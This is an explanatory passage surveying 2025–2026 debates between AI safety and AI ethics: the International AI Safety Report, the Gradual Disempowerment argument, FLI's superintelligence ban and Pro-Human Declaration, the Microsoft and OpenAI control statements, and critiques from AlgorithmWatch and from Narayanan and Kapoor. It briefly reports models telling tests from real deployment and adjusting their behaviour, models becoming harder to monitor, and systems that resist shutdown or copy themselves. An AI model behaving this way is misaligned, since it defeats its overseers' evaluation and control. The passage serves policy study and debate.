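At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the British government announced a review of the science of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 90 contributors. They include Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in 2022. The list also includes Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who measured how rarely ethics and safety papers discuss each other, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who think superintelligence is a poor guide to policy.

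The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), also titled *International AI safety report 2026*, and this makes it easier for people who disagree this much to share it. The contributors recorded their disagreement about loss of control, which some experts consider implausible and others think likely enough to take seriously, according to ASIS International, an association of security managers. The danger grows, according to the report, if a system's goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". In the welfare office, those three groups might want different things from the scoring system, so a system that suited its developer could still be misaligned with the public.

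The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias and privacy. It described discrimination by AI systems as an existing harm, and found that methods for reducing it had improved but often involved trade-offs with accuracy or privacy. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems and no longer has a separate section on bias. AI ethics researchers were better represented among the contributors than their main subject was in the chapters. The EU's code of practice had similarly narrowed its list of compulsory risks during drafting.

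The 2026 edition covers a different human-centred concern, the effect of AI on people's skills and independence. One of its examples, highlighted by the law firm blog Inside Privacy, is that clinicians detected fewer tumours during colonoscopies after several months of working with AI. In the underlying study, from Poland, the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed, but Bainbridge's account of fading skills would predict such a fall.

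Russell also leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name includes the aims of both communities. It held its first conference in February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, just before an international AI summit there, and met in Paris again a year later. A shared conference is a modest step, but the studies of co-authorship and citation suggest that the two fields mostly lack this kind of everyday contact.

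### Losing control without a rebellion

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud, David Krueger and three colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which connects concern for jobs and democracy to existential risk. They argue that humanity could lose control even if every machine did what its owner wanted. Most earlier arguments about losing control involve a machine that deceives or resists people.

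The argument begins with why large institutions serve people at all. Citizens vote and customers choose what to buy, but institutions also need people. A company needs staff, who can strike or leave; a government needs taxpayers and soldiers; and newspapers and film studios need human writers and audiences. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, institutions need people less. A company or country that insists on human workers then falls behind its competitors, so each has a reason to replace people even if most would prefer that nobody did.

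People would keep their votes and savings, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these to give them less influence as well. People without wages have less to spend. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies instead of income tax has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to their protests, a problem already seen in states that depend on oil revenue. Losses in one area also make losses elsewhere more likely, because companies can use their wealth to influence the laws and public opinion that might otherwise have protected workers. In the end, humanity could permanently lose control over its future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

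If the welfare agency replaced all its caseworkers with a system that followed every instruction, officials could carry out a cruel policy that caseworkers would have delayed, leaked to the press or refused to apply. The system would pass any test of obedience, and an off switch would not help claimants, because the officials who could press it would not want to.

The argument holds only if AI replaces most human labour, including any new work people find, and political institutions fail to adapt. Democracies already pay pensions to people who no longer work, and Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth, although it was a democracy before it found the oil. The owners of AI systems would be human too, so part of what the paper describes as humanity's loss might be a transfer of power from most people to a few. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would constrain the owners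 as well, since those who put human interests first would lose out to those who did not.

There is still little evidence on how AI affects jobs. According to Inside Privacy, the 2026 international report found newer research showing no significant effect on overall employment, but possible effects on junior workers in occupations such as software engineering and customer service. Figures from early 2026 cannot show what would happen if machines did nearly all work. But if Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, a union that bargains over automation is also helping to preserve human control.

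### From one demand to 33 principles

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that developers can keep the technology safe and under control. Requiring public support would give people outside the laboratories a veto, but the statement does not specify whether a vote, a law or an opinion poll would be enough to show that support.

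More than 71,000 people signed, 5,000 of them through the campaign group Ekō. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the first. Signatories gave different reasons. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights commissioner, recommends "the path of human-centred AI that serves dignity and justice" in the launch release, which the institute reposted as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Russell describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers think it could cause extinction.

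The institute also released a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure apparently includes everyone except the 5 per cent who supported the current lack of regulation, so it overstates the opposition.

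The statement mentioned lost jobs and civil liberties only as background. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March, turned many such concerns into demands. The Future of Life Institute wrote the preamble and developed the principles in workshops, the last of which brought together about 90 people in New Orleans in January. Its event page, also titled *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists participants from Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Others came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several churches. Colin McGlynn of the campaign group Demand Progress wrote on the page that the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety were counterproductive for both.

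Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped draft the text. At least 94 per cent of those present approved each principle. The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had endorsed its 2017 Asilomar principles, but Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, told Nguyen that corporate interests came to dominate such meetings because of their size and money.

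The declaration repeats the 2025 prohibition almost word for word and adds 32 other principles under five headings.

| Heading | Demands | Who would control what |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | People decide whether to delegate and can override systems; no superintelligence for now; off switches; no systems that copy or improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction; outside review; honest claims about capabilities | Operators control systems, and outside reviewers can stop developers |
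| Avoiding concentration of power | No monopolies, bailouts or exemptions from oversight; shared prosperity; AI that solves real problems; democratic support for major changes to work and society; no irreversible loss of options | The public controls its future |
| Protecting the human experience | Protection for children, families and communities; testing of chatbots for harm to mental health; labels on AI content; no false identities or addictive design | Users and parents can recognise and resist a product's influence |
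| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI; trustworthy systems; freedom of speech, religion and association; rights over personal data; no exploitation of emotional data; tools that strengthen their users | People control their tools and data |
| Responsibility of AI companies | Legal liability; criminal penalties for some executives; independent standards; no undue influence over rules; traceable failures; professional duties for AI used in fields such as medicine and law | Courts and regulators control companies |

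The off-switch principle gives control to "human operators", who would often work for the company that made the system. The public would depend on the other principles to influence those operators. The 2025 statement's only mechanism for this was a prohibition. The declaration adds liability, outside review and democratic decisions about work.

None of the 33 principles mentions bias or discrimination, which are central subjects of AI ethics. If the welfare agency's system scored a claimant unfairly because of her nationality, she could use the principles on data rights, liability and traceable failures, but none of them promises equal treatment. The drafters were far apart politically, and may have found it easier to agree on children and off switches than on discrimination. The declaration also doesn't cover the pay and working conditions of the people who rate AI answers.

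The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supported only the "spirit" of the principles and published its own statement alongside them. It warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable and called for stronger collective bargaining, protection of workers' civil rights and a voice for workers in AI research and development. Unlike the declaration's general appeal to democratic support, these demands would give workers control over decisions inside a company.

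*"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the consumer group Public Citizen among the supporting organisations. Individual signatories included Russell, Bengio and Meredith Whittaker. Whittaker had criticised the 2023 appeals. By 5 December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. Whittaker's signature is better evidence of a change than the total, because most of the other well-known critics of the pause letter were not among the prominent names at the launch.

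Staff from the ACLU and the Electronic Privacy Information Center took part in New Orleans, but the launch release names neither organisation as a supporter. The AFL-CIO's technology institute signed, but the AFL-CIO itself did not, according to a correction to Nguyen's article. Opponents in Silicon Valley and the White House accused the Future of Life Institute of doom-mongering that would slow innovation and help China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.

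Emily Bender, who had co-written the 2023 reply to the pause letter, still opposed working with the letter's organisers when Senator Bernie Sanders hosted Tegmark at a panel on existential risk. In a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) treated the panel as the latest stage in the senator's "descent into doomerism". Sanders had already combined the economy, democracy, privacy and human survival in a single argument in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation (Understanding AI, *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*).

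In a March poll, the institute asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, and developing AI quickly with light regulation. Eighty per cent chose humans in charge and 10 per cent chose fast development. The result shows that the coalition's language is popular across parties, but it is weaker evidence of support for any particular law, since the question as reported did not mention the possible drawbacks of strong limits.

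### Microsoft and OpenAI on human control

Microsoft adopted similar language in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its consumer AI business, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". Suleyman defined this as extremely advanced AI that always serves people and humanity (Windows Central, *Microsoft’s vision for Humanist superintelligence*). Fortune (2025) called the phrase a deliberate attempt to contrast Microsoft with OpenAI and Meta, whose goals sounded more technological. In an interview a month later, Suleyman promised not to continue developing a system with "the potential to run away from us" (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025).

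This is a promise that a company will control its model. Microsoft would judge when a system had become too dangerous, and the public could not enforce the promise. Suleyman's name later appeared near the top of the Pro-Human declaration's list of signatories, with no employer listed. The declaration calls for independent oversight, "not industry self-regulation", and a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists and the public agree to allow it. Someone running a superintelligence team could consistently sign it only if they accepted that people outside the company might stop its work.

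OpenAI went further in late 2026 with a statement on keeping people in control of the future, arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. It therefore proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to show that people can still monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

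The company suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity over *N* pieces is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. At one half, its perplexity is 2, so lower is better. Companies can compare perplexities as long as they test on the same text and divide it up in the same way. But a developer can make a model more capable by giving it tools or more time to reason without improving its perplexity. Predicting text is also a different skill from most human work, so perplexity alone cannot show how far a model exceeds people. OpenAI would use it together with other evaluations.

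OpenAI had already paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, and it says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not lose out to others. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same competitive pressure but apply the argument to the replacement of people rather than to safety.

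OpenAI's statement leaves "society" to decide how far machines should surpass people, but does not explain how society would decide. If developers agree on the thresholds among themselves, the public controls its future only as long as those companies choose limits that people would accept. The Pro-Human signatories instead want the public to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. OpenAI's statement is still more specific than Microsoft's promise, because outsiders could check whether a company had crossed a published threshold.

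### AlgorithmWatch and the case for normal technology

Some critics think all these texts give superintelligence too much attention. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European research and campaign group. They take long-term risks seriously but object to treating AGI as inevitable. They argue that once people assume AGI is coming, public debate narrows to how to align it, and nobody asks which AI systems society wants or who should build them.

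Their second criticism concerns how longtermists weigh extinction risk. Multiplying a small probability of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future lives gives a figure that no present harm can match. But the probability comes from polling experts about something that has never happened, so repeated trials cannot test it as they can the odds of a coin toss. The calculation also leaves out rights that benefits elsewhere cannot outweigh. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two sets of concerns will remain in conflict as long as one method is designed to override the other.

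The objection to the arithmetic is strong against arguments that rely on trillions of future people, but the 2025 statement and the declaration do not rely on them. Both also call on governments to prohibit superintelligence, so they do not treat it as inevitable. AlgorithmWatch's complaint about inevitability fits OpenAI's statement better, because the company writes of "approaching" superintelligence while proposing rules for its development. Loi and colleagues also argue that long-term risks are convenient for companies because they do not threaten present business models, but a prohibition on superintelligence would plainly threaten the several companies trying to build it.

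AlgorithmWatch describes a different route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, and weakened democracies fail to cooperate against existential threats. In its view, longtermists give such complicated chains too little attention. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published eight months earlier, describes a similar chain, so some safety researchers had already begun to study them. AlgorithmWatch proposes building accountability now, through measures that would help people even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Examples include assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights, investigating the conditions of AI workers and testing whether chatbots mislead voters.

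Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the forecast itself. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They separate three stages: researchers improve AI methods, companies turn them into products, and organisations change how they work to use those products. They argue that rapid progress in methods does not remove the delays at the later stages, especially in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to have time to adapt, and predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

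Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A machine can be very capable without having access to a bank account or a power station, and people decide what access to give it. Engineers can limit its permissions, monitor it and build in automatic cut-offs, so safety need not depend on perfect alignment. They argue that a system that took instructions as literally as the one in the paperclip story would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and they worry that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power.

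*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters in which AI rapidly improves itself, treats these delays as less important. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, without waiting for hospitals to adopt it, so the most dangerous systems might arrive before the rest of the economy has changed. Defenders of the normal-technology view answer that AI research also has bottlenecks, such as the time experiments take.

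Events in 2026 gave each side some support. OpenAI's pause showed that a company can stop and repair its most advanced systems, as engineers of any normal technology sometimes must. In Anthropic's experiment with programming agents, an automated check stopped most dangerous commands, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for several layers of protection. But the human testers approved most of the same commands. If supervising AI is to become a common job, most people will need far better tools and working conditions.

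Their reply to the paperclip story has also become less reassuring. It assumes that a dangerous system would reveal itself in low-stakes use, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* highlights the international report's finding that models increasingly tell tests from real deployment and adjust their behaviour. A model could then behave well until someone gave it more access. Trials in real but unimportant work would still catch failures that the model had no reason or ability to hide.

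In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with several of the *AI 2027* forecasters. The two groups still disagreed about how soon AI might surpass people at nearly everything, but agreed that an AI able to do so would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that nobody should yet put AI in charge of critical systems, and that governments need more information about what companies are building.
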